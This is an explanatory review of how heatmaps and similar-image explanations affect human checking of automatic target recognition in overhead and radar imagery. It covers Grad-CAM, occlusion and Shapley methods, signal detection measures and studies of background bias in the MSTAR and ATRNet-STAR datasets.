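# Heatmaps and similar-image explanations for checking target recognition in overhead imagery

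## What the reviewer has to decide, and how success is measured

Automatic target recognition (ATR) software finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns each one a class, such as a type of aircraft or armoured vehicle. Much of this data is overhead imagery, or pictures of the ground taken by camera or radar from satellites, aircraft and drones. People cannot look through all of it, so the software makes a first pass and a person checks what it marks. The software usually gives a label and a score without reasons, and developers have tried to supply reasons in two visual formats. A saliency map, or heatmap, colours the pixels that influenced the output most. An example-based explanation shows labelled images that the model treats as similar to the one under review. It is unclear whether either format helps the reviewer reject the model's mistakes or only makes the mistakes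 look well founded.

### From sensor to target nomination

*User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues, who all worked for the defence company Raytheon, describes a typical chain of work. Sensors in space, in the air and on the ground send in data. Recognition algorithms, possibly from several vendors and of uneven reliability, search the data and highlight potential targets. Human analysts then assess whether the evidence supports or contradicts their hypothesis, and nominate targets. Raytheon Technologies' *Trusting AI when the stakes are high* (2021), a piece of company publicity, describes the same division of labour, in which software flags the images an operator may need to look at. In *PAHD* (2024), on radar images of military vehicles, Wijeratne, Zhang and colleagues also leave the final decision to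 commanding officers.

Stramandinoli and colleagues want explanations to help operators verify that the identified target is the correct one, so that operators either gain confidence in the result or know when to override it. An explanation could easily make operators more confident without helping them know when to override the result. The researchers report no trial with users, though they say that judging an explanation's usefulness takes experiments with people.

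Even a good model can leave the reviewer with many false detections to override. Kneusel and Mozer (2016), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, trained a neural network to find the restaurants of one fast-food chain in satellite images. On small test patches, it recognised 88.6% of those with a restaurant and correctly rejected 99.5% of those without. But a full image has many more places where the network can make a mistake. When the researchers drew a box wherever the network's confidence reached one half, they got an average of six boxes per image. No image held more than one restaurant, so on average at least five of those boxes were false.

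For each chip (a small image cut out around one candidate object), the reviewer accepts or rejects the model's detection. A detection is wrong if there is no target there or if the object belongs to another class. Targets the model missed never reach the reviewer, so explaining its detections cannot recover them. The reviewer judges one image at a time, whereas someone auditing a model decides, usually from many images, whether it relies on the wrong features in general. An explanation format that works well for one of these tasks could therefore be useless for the other.

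### Overhead images

A camera image taken from orbit lacks most of what people use to recognise things. At 50 centimetres per pixel, a tank seven metres long and three and a half wide covers about 14 by 7 pixels, or roughly a hundred. The view from above hides the side profile by which most people recognise a vehicle, and the object may point in any direction. Colour is often missing too. Kneusel and Mozer converted their images to greyscale because, they write, professional analysts look almost exclusively at greyscale imagery.

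Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) differs even more from everyday sight. The sensor sends out pulses and records the energy that returns, so it works at night, and its long wavelengths let it form images through cloud. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, ten-metre resolution from orbit at a wavelength of about five centimetres would normally require an antenna about 4,250 metres long. SAR captures fine detail with a much shorter antenna by combining the echoes the antenna collects along its path.

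A radar image maps echo strength, so brightness has little to do with how a surface looks to the eye. Calm water and other smooth surfaces appear black because they reflect the pulse away from the sensor, while rough surfaces scatter some of it back and appear brighter, according to NASA's rules of thumb for reading radar images. Where level ground meets an upright side, the pulse can bounce off both and return directly to the sensor. This double bounce gives a much stronger return than scatter from vegetation, according to NASA's *An Introduction to Synthetic Aperture Radar (SAR) and Its Applications* (2024). Buildings, bridges and other human-made objects therefore tend to show up as bright spots, the Alaska Satellite Facility notes. Anything steep also casts a radar shadow, an area behind it that the beam cannot reach. Because the sensor looks sideways, the echo from the top of a tall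 object can overlap other signals, an effect called layover. A grainy pattern called speckle covers the whole image because the radar cannot resolve individual scatterers.

A vehicle in a SAR chip appears as a cluster of bright points beside a dark patch, its shadow. The cluster changes when the vehicle turns. The shadow carries information about the vehicle's shape, so it counts as evidence about the object. Everything in the chip except the object and its shadow is clutter. These features affect how to interpret the experiments with people, most of which use ordinary photographs. People can often tell at once whether the label on a photograph of a bird is right, but those without training mostly cannot do this with a SAR chip, so they have little to check the model's label or explanation against.

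### Where wrong detections come from

Some errors occur because the model relies on the background. Suppose that nearly every training image of a certain missile launcher shows it on a dirt track at the edge of a wood. The track and trees are then a spurious cue, correlated with the class in the data but not part of the object, and the model may report a launcher when an image shows a farm lorry in a similar spot. A reviewer who learned that the output depended on the trees would have a reason to doubt it, but not a conclusive one, because surroundings are often good evidence. Kneusel and Mozer suggest that people added something to their network precisely because people know that restaurants tend to be on major streets and at intersections.

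Other errors come from the object itself. A civilian lorry can have the same size and outline as a military one, and an adversary can use a decoy to imitate a real target. In these cases the model may well have responded to the right part of the image. A heatmap that highlights the decoy, or a row of similar images showing real launchers, would then describe the model's behaviour accurately but still support a false report. Explanations are likely to do the most harm in this situation, which an opponent can create deliberately.

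Noise and poor image quality, such as blur, haze, speckle or too few pixels, account for the rest. In these cases the chip may not contain enough information for anyone to name the object, and the sensible response is to reject the detection or ask for another image. No explanation can restore detail that the sensor did not record. If the similar images are sharper than the chip, a reviewer could even be tempted to use them to fill in the missing detail.

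### What the two formats put on the screen

A saliency map usually appears as a coloured layer over the chip, with warm colours where the estimated influence on the output was greatest. *Xaitk-Saliency*, a paper by Hu, Tunison and colleagues on an open-source toolkit for making these maps, describes them as a common form of explanation. The map shows only location, so if an aircraft's wing is red, the reviewer still has to work out whether the wing's length, angle or shadow made the difference. Stramandinoli and colleagues consider this a weakness because they think analysts would prefer explanations in terms of concepts they already use.

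With an example-based explanation, the reviewer compares the chip with a few labelled images, typically from the model's training data. If those images all show one aircraft type and the aircraft in the chip has a different tail, the reviewer can notice the mismatch without knowing anything about neural networks. But the reviewer has to infer which resemblance affected the model's output, and the display can only include images that somebody has collected and labelled.

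### Hits, false acceptances and discrimination

A reviewer's hit rate is the share of right detections that the reviewer accepts, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong detections accepted. Psychologists analyse such pairs of rates with signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out in detail in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Under this theory, each chip gives the reviewer a stronger or weaker impression that the detection is right. Right detections give stronger impressions on average, but the distributions for right and wrong detections overlap. The reviewer accepts every chip whose impression exceeds some threshold.

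This picture separates two things that a plain count of correct answers mixes up. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions in units of their standard deviation. It measures how well the reviewer tells right detections from wrong ones, and a value of zero means not at all. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the neutral point midway between the averages. A negative c means that the reviewer leans towards accepting, a positive c towards rejecting. With H for the hit rate and F for the false acceptance rate:

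d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of the standard normal distribution lies, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.975) is 1.96.

An invented example shows why the distinction matters. A model produces 100 detections, 80 right and 20 wrong. A reviewer checks them without explanations, then checks a comparable batch with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
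|---|---|---|
| Right detections accepted (of 80) | 72 | 78 |
| Wrong detections accepted (of 20) | 10 | 15 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 82 | 83 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 97.5% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 75% |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| Criterion c | −0.64 | −1.32 |

Accuracy rises by one point, which would look like a small success in a study that reported only accuracy. But false acceptances rise by half. The reviewer is no better at telling right detections from wrong ones and just accepts detections more readily. If the explanations had exposed errors, the reviewer might have accepted 72 right and 5 wrong detections, for an accuracy of 87% and a d′ of about 1.96.

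Accuracy is a poor guide here partly because right detections outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so a reviewer who accepted everything without looking would score 80%. Changing the mix can even reverse the result. If half of the detections were wrong and the reviewer behaved as in the table, accuracy would fall from 70% without explanations to about 61% with them, at the same d′. Experimenters often choose the mix for convenience, so an accuracy figure from one study may not carry over to a working system with a different error rate. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives a similar example of two people who score 84% and 74% correct in a memory test but have the same d′ of 2.0, because the lower scorer says "yes" more often.

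Leaning towards acceptance is not a fault in itself. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same measures to people who receive advice from an AI system, and finds that taking more advice improves performance when the system is more accurate than the person. In the invented example, the reviewer accepts six more real targets but also five more false ones. That may be acceptable if acceptance only sends another drone to look, but five more false targets are a serious problem if acceptance leads towards a strike. The reviewer's superiors could in any case have produced the same shift by telling the reviewer to be less strict, so an explanation should be judged by whether it raises d′.

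According to Stanislaw and Todorov, d′ is independent of the criterion only if both distributions are normal and equally wide, and accept-or-reject answers alone cannot test that. Small samples are a more common problem, since with 20 wrong detections a single decision changes the false acceptance rate by five percentage points. Studies also differ in what they call the signal. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs. If wrong outputs rather than correct ones are the signal, and rejecting them counts as a hit, d′ stays the same but c changes sign.

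An aid can increase false acceptances and still improve discrimination. In their last experiment, Kneusel and Mozer asked 90 online participants to look for restaurants in satellite images, some plain, some with boxes and some with a red tint that grew stronger with the network's confidence. Participants found 18% of the restaurants unaided, 29% with boxes and 34% with the tint. With either aid, they also marked more false locations in images that contained no restaurant. But discrimination, measured by d′ computed over all participants together, rose from 1.90 unaided to 2.49 with boxes and 2.70 with the tint.

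The result applies only partly to reviewing detections. The participants were novices searching whole images, and the colour showed them where the network's confidence was high but not why. Much of the gain presumably came from seeing the network's output at all. A reviewer of ATR detections already has that output in the form of the detection, so a heatmap or a set of similar images has to add information to it.

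## How heatmaps and similar images are produced, and what they can reveal

Heatmaps and similar images both come from numbers that a recognition network calculates while classifying an image. Developers designed many of the methods for convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image and then further filters over the results. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of values that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Early filters typically respond to edges and spots, and later ones to larger structures such as parts of objects. The network's last layers combine the final feature maps into one score per class.

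### Grad-CAM

The best-known heatmap method is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). The paper had more than 20,000 citations by the time of Müller's review *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (2024). The method starts with the score y that the network gives one class, normally the class it reported, before it converts scores into probabilities.

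The software first calculates the gradient of y with respect to every value in the last feature maps, which is the rate at which y would rise if that value rose. It then averages the gradients across each feature map, so that map k gets a single weight αₖ. Finally, it adds up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

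Here Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, Z is the number of cells in the map, and L is the heatmap. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values because the cells that have them probably belong to other classes. They found that the maps located objects less well without this step.

Suppose a network has reduced a chip to a two-by-two grid. A vehicle is at the top left, a metal fence is at the bottom right, and open field fills the other two cells. The network has two feature maps, one responding to bright clusters and the other to smooth ground. Its output for the chip is "missile launcher".

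| Cell | Map 1: value | Map 1: gradient | Map 2: value | Map 2: gradient | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left (vehicle) | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right (field) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom left (field) | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| Bottom right (fence) | 4 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 4 | 4 |

The gradients for the first map average (3 + 1 + 1 − 1) / 4 = 1, and those for the second average −1. The weighted sum is therefore the first map minus the second. The heatmap marks the vehicle and the fence equally strongly and leaves the field blank.

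Before display, the software normally rescales the values to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges the grid to the size of the chip. Because of the rescaling, nearly every heatmap has a red spot somewhere, whether the class score was high or low. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, by amounts too small to notice, until the network assigned a probability above 99.99% to "airliner". Heatmaps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still marked the right animals, although the network now gave those classes almost no probability. The researchers count this as robustness, but for a reviewer it means that a heatmap can mark an object correctly even when the network gives that class a low probability.

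### Hiding parts of the image

Another way to find out which pixels matter is to cover some of them and run the network again. Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, apply this method, known as occlusion, to images of natural terrain features. They slide a black patch across the image one pixel at a time and record how far the probability of the class drops:

importance at (i, j) = P − P′(i, j)

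P is the probability for the intact image, and P′(i, j) is the probability with the patch centred on pixel (i, j). Computing P′ for every pixel of a 128 × 128 chip takes more than 16,000 runs of the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and part of a backward pass. However, occlusion does not require access to the model's internals, so it can be used on closed software from a vendor. Hu and colleagues built their toolkit from methods of this kind for the same reason. One of them, RISE, covers the image with many random masks and weights the masks by the resulting scores. D-RISE adapts the idea to networks that locate objects as well as classify them.

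LIME hides superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels with similar brightness, instead of squares. The outlines in a LIME map therefore follow edges in the image, and a neat outline around a vehicle is weak evidence of how precisely the model used the vehicle's shape.

SHAP approximates the Shapley value, a quantity from game theory that averages a part's contribution to the score over every order in which the parts could be added. It can credit parts that occlusion misses. Suppose a model's launcher score is 0.9 if the chip contains the vehicle, the dirt track or both, and 0.1 if it contains neither. Covering either one alone does not change the score, so an occlusion map made with a patch that covers one at a time would be blank. The Shapley calculation adds the parts one by one. Whichever comes first raises the score by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of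 0.4. Hsu and Li mention that occlusion can underestimate a feature when others already push the output to its limit. This weakness could easily matter for a vehicle in its usual setting.

Covering pixels also creates an image unlike those the network trained on. Hsu and Li note the concern that masks may introduce false structures and produce unexpected outputs. Radar images seem especially prone to this problem because a black patch resembles a radar shadow or calm water. The score could then drop because of the apparent shadow as well as whatever the patch hid.

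Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion on 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254, where 1 would mean both methods rank the pixels identically. Older methods scored between 0.168 and 0.220, so the researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful to the model. But 0.254 is weak agreement, so a reviewer could see noticeably different heatmaps for the same detection depending on which method the developer chose.

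### What a heatmap leaves out

Grad-CAM's resolution depends on how far the network shrinks its input. ResNet-50, a common recognition network, turns a 224-by-224-pixel image into feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, as in *PCNN* (2023) by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues. Each cell corresponds to 32 by 32 pixels. At that scale, a 128-pixel chip becomes a map of 4 by 4 cells, and a vehicle 45 pixels long spans about 1.4 cells. The 14-pixel tank mentioned earlier would span less than half a cell.

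Enlarging the chip to 224 pixels first would spread the 45-pixel vehicle over about 2.5 of 7 cells, still too coarse to tell a lorry's cab from its load. Interpolation then smooths the cells into a rounded blob that looks more precise than the underlying calculation. With occlusion, the patch size limits the detail instead, and a smaller patch may hide too little to change the score.

Even the position of a cell is only a rough guide to the pixels behind it. A cell in the last feature maps depends on pixels well outside its own square because every layer of filters also draws on neighbouring cells. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) built a network whose last feature maps had 14 rows and cut the lowest nine off from the layers that calculate the class scores. Those nine rows correspond to the bottom 144 of the image's 224 pixel rows, but only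 the bottom 54 lost all influence on the output, so the remaining cells must have drawn on pixels up to 90 rows below their own squares. Influence at that distance may be slight, but red over a vehicle could come partly from the track beside it.

Even a sharp heatmap shows only location, as Müller also notes. Hu and colleagues imagine two models that detect aircraft in overhead images, one from wings and engines and the other from the aircraft's shadow. A heatmap could distinguish them because the cues are in different places. It could not distinguish a model that recognises the tubes of a launcher from one that responds to any bright metal in the same pixels. When Hu and colleagues compared two detectors on drone images, they reported that one relied on pedestrians' heads and feet and the other more on their torsos. The researchers identified these body parts themselves from the locations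 shown on the maps.

People can interpret heatmaps too generously. Selvaraju and colleagues examined images that a network had misclassified and concluded that the heatmaps made the mistakes "seem justifiable". That helps a developer understand how an error arose, but a reviewer may accept a wrong label more readily when there appears to be a good reason for it.

### Whether the heatmap reflects the model

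In the two-by-two example, Grad-CAM mistakenly coloured the fence as strongly as the vehicle. Suppose that the network calculates its class score in a single final layer, multiplying each feature-map value by its gradient and adding up the results. The vehicle's cell then contributed 4 × 3 = 12, each field cell contributed −2, and the fence contributed 4 × (−1) = −4, so the fence lowered the score for "launcher". The error arose because Grad-CAM used the map's average gradient of 1 instead of the fence's own gradient of −1.

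Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, identified this problem and proposed multiplying each value by its own gradient instead. They prove that HiResCAM marks only locations that raised the class score, provided the network ends in one such layer. Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested Grad-CAM on a partly disconnected network in which the bottom 24% of the image could not affect the output, and Grad-CAM still highlighted some of that area. The network ranked the right class among its top five in 87% of cases.

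This fault depends on the network's design. If the network averages each feature map to one number just before a single final layer, the gradient is the same in every cell of a map, so averaging it changes nothing. Draelos and Carin prove that Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps in that case. Standard ResNets are built this way, so a developer can avoid the fault by choosing such a network or by using HiResCAM with another network that has a single final layer.

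Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested faithfulness more broadly in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a heatmap meant to explain a trained model should change if the model loses what it has learned. In one check, they replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those from a properly trained network.

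Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test. Guided Backpropagation, which produces crisp pictures by discarding negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network the researchers randomised. The maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a recognition model. Some other methods gave mixed results. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation even though the signs of the underlying values were scrambled, so someone looking only at the picture could have mistaken it for a sound explanation.

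In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) objected that the choice of images could have produced these failures. If an image contains a single centred object, trained and untrained networks may both respond mostly to that object, and their heatmaps would then match even if the method had no fault. To avoid this, the researchers joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided Backpropagation now marked only the relevant photograph for the trained network, but both for untrained ones.

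Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a different weakness in the randomisation check. It rewards maps that change a great deal, so maps of pure noise score very well. Some similarity should also be expected when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower layers stay intact. If those layers do not respond to a smooth lake surface, for example, no faithful map should mark the lake before or after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also tested each method by covering the pixels it ranked highest and measuring the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient on this test but worse on the randomisation check.

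A heatmap must depend on the model it is meant to explain, and neither reply disputes this. They disagree with how well randomisation measures that dependence, and the evidence supports using it only as a minimum requirement. Grad-CAM, for example, passes the randomisation tests but can still mark pixels that had no effect. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends the two checks to networks that also locate objects, which are closer to ATR than the classifiers in the original work. Running any version of these tests is a job for developers, since a reviewer viewing one chip has no means of doing so.

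Yona and Greenfeld's objection applies directly to chips, which are made to have one candidate object near the centre, so almost any method that favours bright or central structures will produce a plausible heatmap. In *A Multi-Weight Self-Matching Visual Explanation for CNNs on SAR Images*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared methods on radar images of ships and aircraft, judging 14 examples by eye. They found Grad-CAM's maps too diffuse and in some cases centred on the background, and they preferred their own method, whose maps covered the targets almost completely.

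But Sun and colleagues' method multiplies the feature maps by the radar image. Ships and aircraft are bright in such images, so the multiplication favours the target whatever the network relied on. Adebayo and colleagues had warned of this effect after finding that the structure of the input dominates when the input is multiplied by the gradient. Sun and colleagues also used a ResNet-50, in which averaging gradients over the last layer should do no harm, so the heat on the background may have correctly shown that the background influenced the output. If so, the tidier heatmap would hide that influence, which is what the reviewer most needs to know about.

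### Retrieving similar images

Example-based explanations start from the same final feature maps. The software averages each map to a single number and joins these numbers into a feature vector, which has 2,048 entries for ResNet-50. It has already computed such a vector for every image in a library, usually the labelled training set. It then measures the straight-line distance between the chip's vector and each library vector, and displays the closest images. Nguyen and colleagues use this procedure on photographs of birds, cars and dogs.

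The developer also has to choose which part of the library to search. For example, an invented model has only two features and a library of six images, three of lorries and three of launchers. It classifies an image as a launcher whenever the first feature minus 0.3 times the second exceeds 3.3, and this rule is correct for all six library images. A new chip with features (5, 5) scores 3.5, so the model classifies it as a launcher.

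| Library image | Features | Distance from the chip | Rank in whole library | Rank among launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry A | (5, 6) | 1.00 | 1 | – |
| Lorry B | (4, 4) | 1.41 | 2 | – |
| Launcher A | (7, 5) | 2.00 | 3 | 1 |
| Lorry C | (3, 6) | 2.24 | 4 | – |
| Launcher B | (8, 6) | 3.16 | 5 | 2 |
| Launcher C | (9, 8) | 5.00 | 6 | 3 |

With three images on display, a search of the whole library returns two lorries and one launcher, which gives the reviewer good reason to doubt the report. A search restricted to the predicted class returns three launchers, as it would for any chip that the model called a launcher, even a picture of a barn. Their labels are therefore no evidence that the model is right. The reviewer can still notice that the chip looks unlike the launchers, but cannot see the lorry that fits better. Nguyen and colleagues propose a third arrangement, which shows one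 image from each of the classes that the model ranks highest.

A search of the whole library is not an independent check either. Training tends to place images with the same label close together in feature space, so a wrongly labelled chip will often have neighbours that share the wrong label. In the earlier example of launchers at the edge of a wood, the farm lorry could be placed near the launchers because the average over each feature map includes the trees. An attentive reviewer might notice that the images have only the trees in common, but another might see three launchers and accept the label.

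The nearest images also don't show why the model gave its output. In the example, the rule gives the first feature more than three times the weight of the second, but the distance weights them equally. Lorry A comes first because it matches the chip exactly on the first feature and differs slightly on the second. A search also always returns the nearest images, however far away they are, so an object of a kind missing from the library still appears beside labelled images of something else.

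### How much a well-placed heatmap should count

A reviewer who sees the heatmap fall on the object may feel reassured. How much reassurance is justified depends on how often the same thing happens when the model is wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 70% of detections are right and that the heatmap falls on the object in 90% of the right ones. Dividing this 90% by the corresponding rate for wrong detections gives the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem then states:

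odds after seeing the heatmap = odds before × likelihood ratio

Before the heatmap is considered, the odds that the detection is correct are 70 to 30, or 2.33. If the heatmap falls on the object in 90% of correct detections and 80% of wrong ones, a heatmap on the object has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. This raises the odds to 2.63, a probability of about 72%. When the heatmap misses the object, the ratio is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The table gives the results for three possible models.

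| Heatmap on the object in wrong detections | Probability that the detection is right, heatmap on the object | Probability that the detection is right, heatmap off the object |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 25% |
| 80% | 72% | 54% |
| 90% | 70% | 70% |

The 30% row describes a model whose mistakes come mainly from the background. The heatmap is most useful here when it misses the object, because the detection is then probably wrong. In the 80% row, a detection is still more likely right than wrong when the heatmap misses, so a reviewer who needed only better-than-even odds would make the same decision without the heatmap. The 90% row fits mistakes about the object itself, such as taking a good decoy for a real target, where the heatmap falls in the right place whether the detection is right or wrong.

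A reviewer who accepted every detection whose heatmap fell on the object, and rejected the rest, would have a hit rate of 90% and a false acceptance rate equal to the figure in the first column. The reviewer's sensitivity in signal detection terms (d′) would be about 1.81 in the first row, 0.44 in the second and zero in the third, even though the heatmaps could look equally convincing in all three.

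Coarse or unfaithful heatmaps tend to move a model down the table. If one cell covers both the vehicle and the track, the heatmap will appear to fall on the vehicle even when the track produced the score. A method that highlights bright objects regardless of the model has the same effect. The test's value also depends on operating conditions. Suppose half of the wrong detections come from the background and half from look-alikes, and the heatmap falls on the object in 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. The overall rate is 50%, so a well-placed heatmap raises the probability that a detection is correct from 70% to about 81%. But nine out of ten wrong detections that pass this test are look-alikes, and an opponent can weaken the test by setting out more of them.

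The same arithmetic applies to similar images. If the search covers only the predicted class, the labels always match the prediction, whether the detection is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the search covers the whole library, all three labels might match in 85% of right detections and 60% of wrong ones. A full match would then raise the probability that the detection is right to about 77%, and any mismatch would lower it to about 47%.

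Both calculations count only evidence that the reviewer does not already have. The heatmap, the neighbours and the confidence score all come from one network, so they can be wrong together, and a reviewer who treats them as independent evidence will be too confident. For example, if detections with misplaced heatmaps also tend to have low scores, a reviewer who has already allowed for the low score should give the heatmap less weight.

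## Tests on recognition models without human reviewers

A misplaced heatmap is useful evidence only if a substantial share of the model's mistakes come from the background. Researchers can test how much a network depends on the background without reviewers by hiding part of each chip and counting how many chips the network still classifies correctly. Most such tests use radar images of vehicles, and most of those use one dataset.

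### Background bias in MSTAR

The dataset is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. It contains radar chips of ten military vehicles, mostly tanks and armoured carriers. In the standard test, a network trains on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° (the radar pointed 17° below the horizontal) and is then tested on identifying the vehicles in chips taken at 15°. Networks now identify about 99% correctly.

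The recognition models can do well without the vehicle because the training and test chips show much the same ground. Shaya (2026), in the single-author preprint *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, traces this discovery to Schumacher and colleagues, who showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored well by using the shared clutter. They warned against expecting similar results in real conditions. Zhou and colleagues later trained a network on clutter alone, and it correctly identified more than 40% of the vehicles, compared with 10% for guessing. When Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in the test chips, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

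Heiligers and Huizing (2018), whose results Shaya also summarises, applied Grad-CAM to a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten classes. Yet vehicle pixels alone were enough for 97.2% accuracy, and shadows alone for 77.0%. The clutter bias is well enough known that *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* gives it as a reason for collecting new images.

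### Hiding regions from a trained network

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole MSTAR chips and blacked out the target, its shadow or the clutter in the test chips. They took the region outlines from an existing set of region maps. The table gives the percentage of chips the network classified correctly for four of the ten vehicles and for all ten together.

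| Vehicle | Whole chip | Target hidden | Shadow hidden | Clutter hidden | Only clutter visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 self-propelled gun | 97 | 5 | 97 | 4 | 8 |
| BTR70 personnel carrier | 100 | 29 | 98 | 5 | 70 |
| ZIL lorry | 97 | 97 | 74 | 34 | 97 |
| ZSU air-defence vehicle | 99 | 4 | 72 | 99 | 4 |
| All ten | 98 | 27 | 65 | 33 | 23 |

Over all ten vehicles, hiding the clutter reduced accuracy almost as much as hiding the target, but the effect varied widely by vehicle. The network recognised the ZSU from the vehicle alone and most BTR70s from the clutter alone, but needed both for the 2S1. The result for the ZIL lorry is harder to interpret. Belloni and colleagues suspect that the network may answer "ZIL" whenever its confidence is low, which would give a high score on ZIL chips with any part hidden. The network had no "no vehicle" option.

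Some of these numbers also depend on the use of black to hide parts of the image. A shadow is already dark, so blacking it out should change little, but accuracy fell to 65%. For the BTR70, clutter alone gave 70% accuracy and clutter plus shadow only 29%, which is hard to explain if the figures measure only information, since adding the shadow doesn't remove any. Belloni and colleagues recommend filling the hidden areas with simulated clutter instead. They also point out that clutter pixels may contain real evidence about the vehicle. A pulse that bounces between the vehicle and the ground takes longer to return, so its echo can appear outside the vehicle's outline.

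Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, divided the credit among the regions with Shapley values. They used the same region maps, which come from 3D models of the vehicles, and they note that some outlines do not fully match the radar image. There are only three regions, so it takes just eight runs of the network per chip to cover every combination of visible and hidden regions. Let v be the network's score for the right class, with C, T and S standing for visible clutter, target and shadow, and with noise in place of whatever is hidden. The clutter's value is then

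φ(C) = ⅓ [v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(C,T) − v(T)] + ⅙ [v(C,S) − v(S)] + ⅓ [v(C,T,S) − v(T,S)]

Each weight is the fraction of the six possible orders in which the clutter joins at that point. For example, the clutter comes first in two of the six orders, so the first weight is one third.

Across eight networks, clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit. Its share was highest in ConvNeXtTiny, where the vehicle received only 27%, yet this network was also the most accurate, at 98.2%. A buyer comparing networks on accuracy would choose it over one that scored 97.2% with 53% of the credit going to the vehicle and 27% to clutter.

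It may seem odd that grass can identify a tank. Li and colleagues trace part of the effect to the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the target's pixels with that of the clutter:

ratio in decibels = 20 log₁₀ (mean target brightness / mean clutter brightness)

This ratio differs from class to class, and the pattern is nearly the same in the training and test chips. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, but the height, density and water content of the vegetation can change the echo. To test the explanation, the researchers rescaled the clutter to give each chip a random ratio between 11 and 14 decibels, which makes the vehicle 3.5 to 5 times as bright as the ground. The clutter's share of the credit decreased but stayed substantial in the larger networks. The researchers attribute the remainder to the clutter's texture, which rescaling doesn't change.

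A reviewer would have trouble spotting a cue like this. People do not notice a slight difference in the average brightness of grass in a speckled image, and colouring the grass red would not show them what to look for. A dirt track beside a launcher is visible, so a reviewer who sees it coloured red can consider whether it matters.

### Training networks on the background alone

In a different kind of test, Shaya trained a separate network on each kind of masked chip. The hidden area was a square around the vehicle, filled with zeros. The square was the same size on every chip in a dataset, because one fitted to the vehicle would have revealed the vehicle's length. The software stretched the contrast using only the visible pixels, so the black area could not alter the brightness of the rest. Shaya trained each network three times from different random seeds and averaged the results.

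The main network was ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on ordinary photographs. When a square of 96 by 96 pixels covered all but a 16-pixel frame around the edge of each MSTAR chip, the network still identified 73.3% of the vehicles. With a 64-pixel square, it identified 74.9%. Shaya concludes that class information is spread throughout the clutter. Shadows are unlikely to explain the result. A vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a shadow about 9 metres long at a depression angle of 15°, so the tip could extend beyond the square. But the larger square must hide much more shadow than the smaller one, and accuracy was almost the same with both.

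Shaya then repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a much larger set of radar chips showing 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes. The dataset's creators had criticised MSTAR for its single grass field and for the false correlation between target and background. With an 80-pixel square hiding each vehicle, the network named 63.3% of them correctly, against 2.5% for guessing. Vehicles in this dataset are not always centred, so their position might have revealed the class. However, a network that received only the square's position reached 5.2%, so position explains very little of the accuracy.

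| Visible to the network | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chip | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

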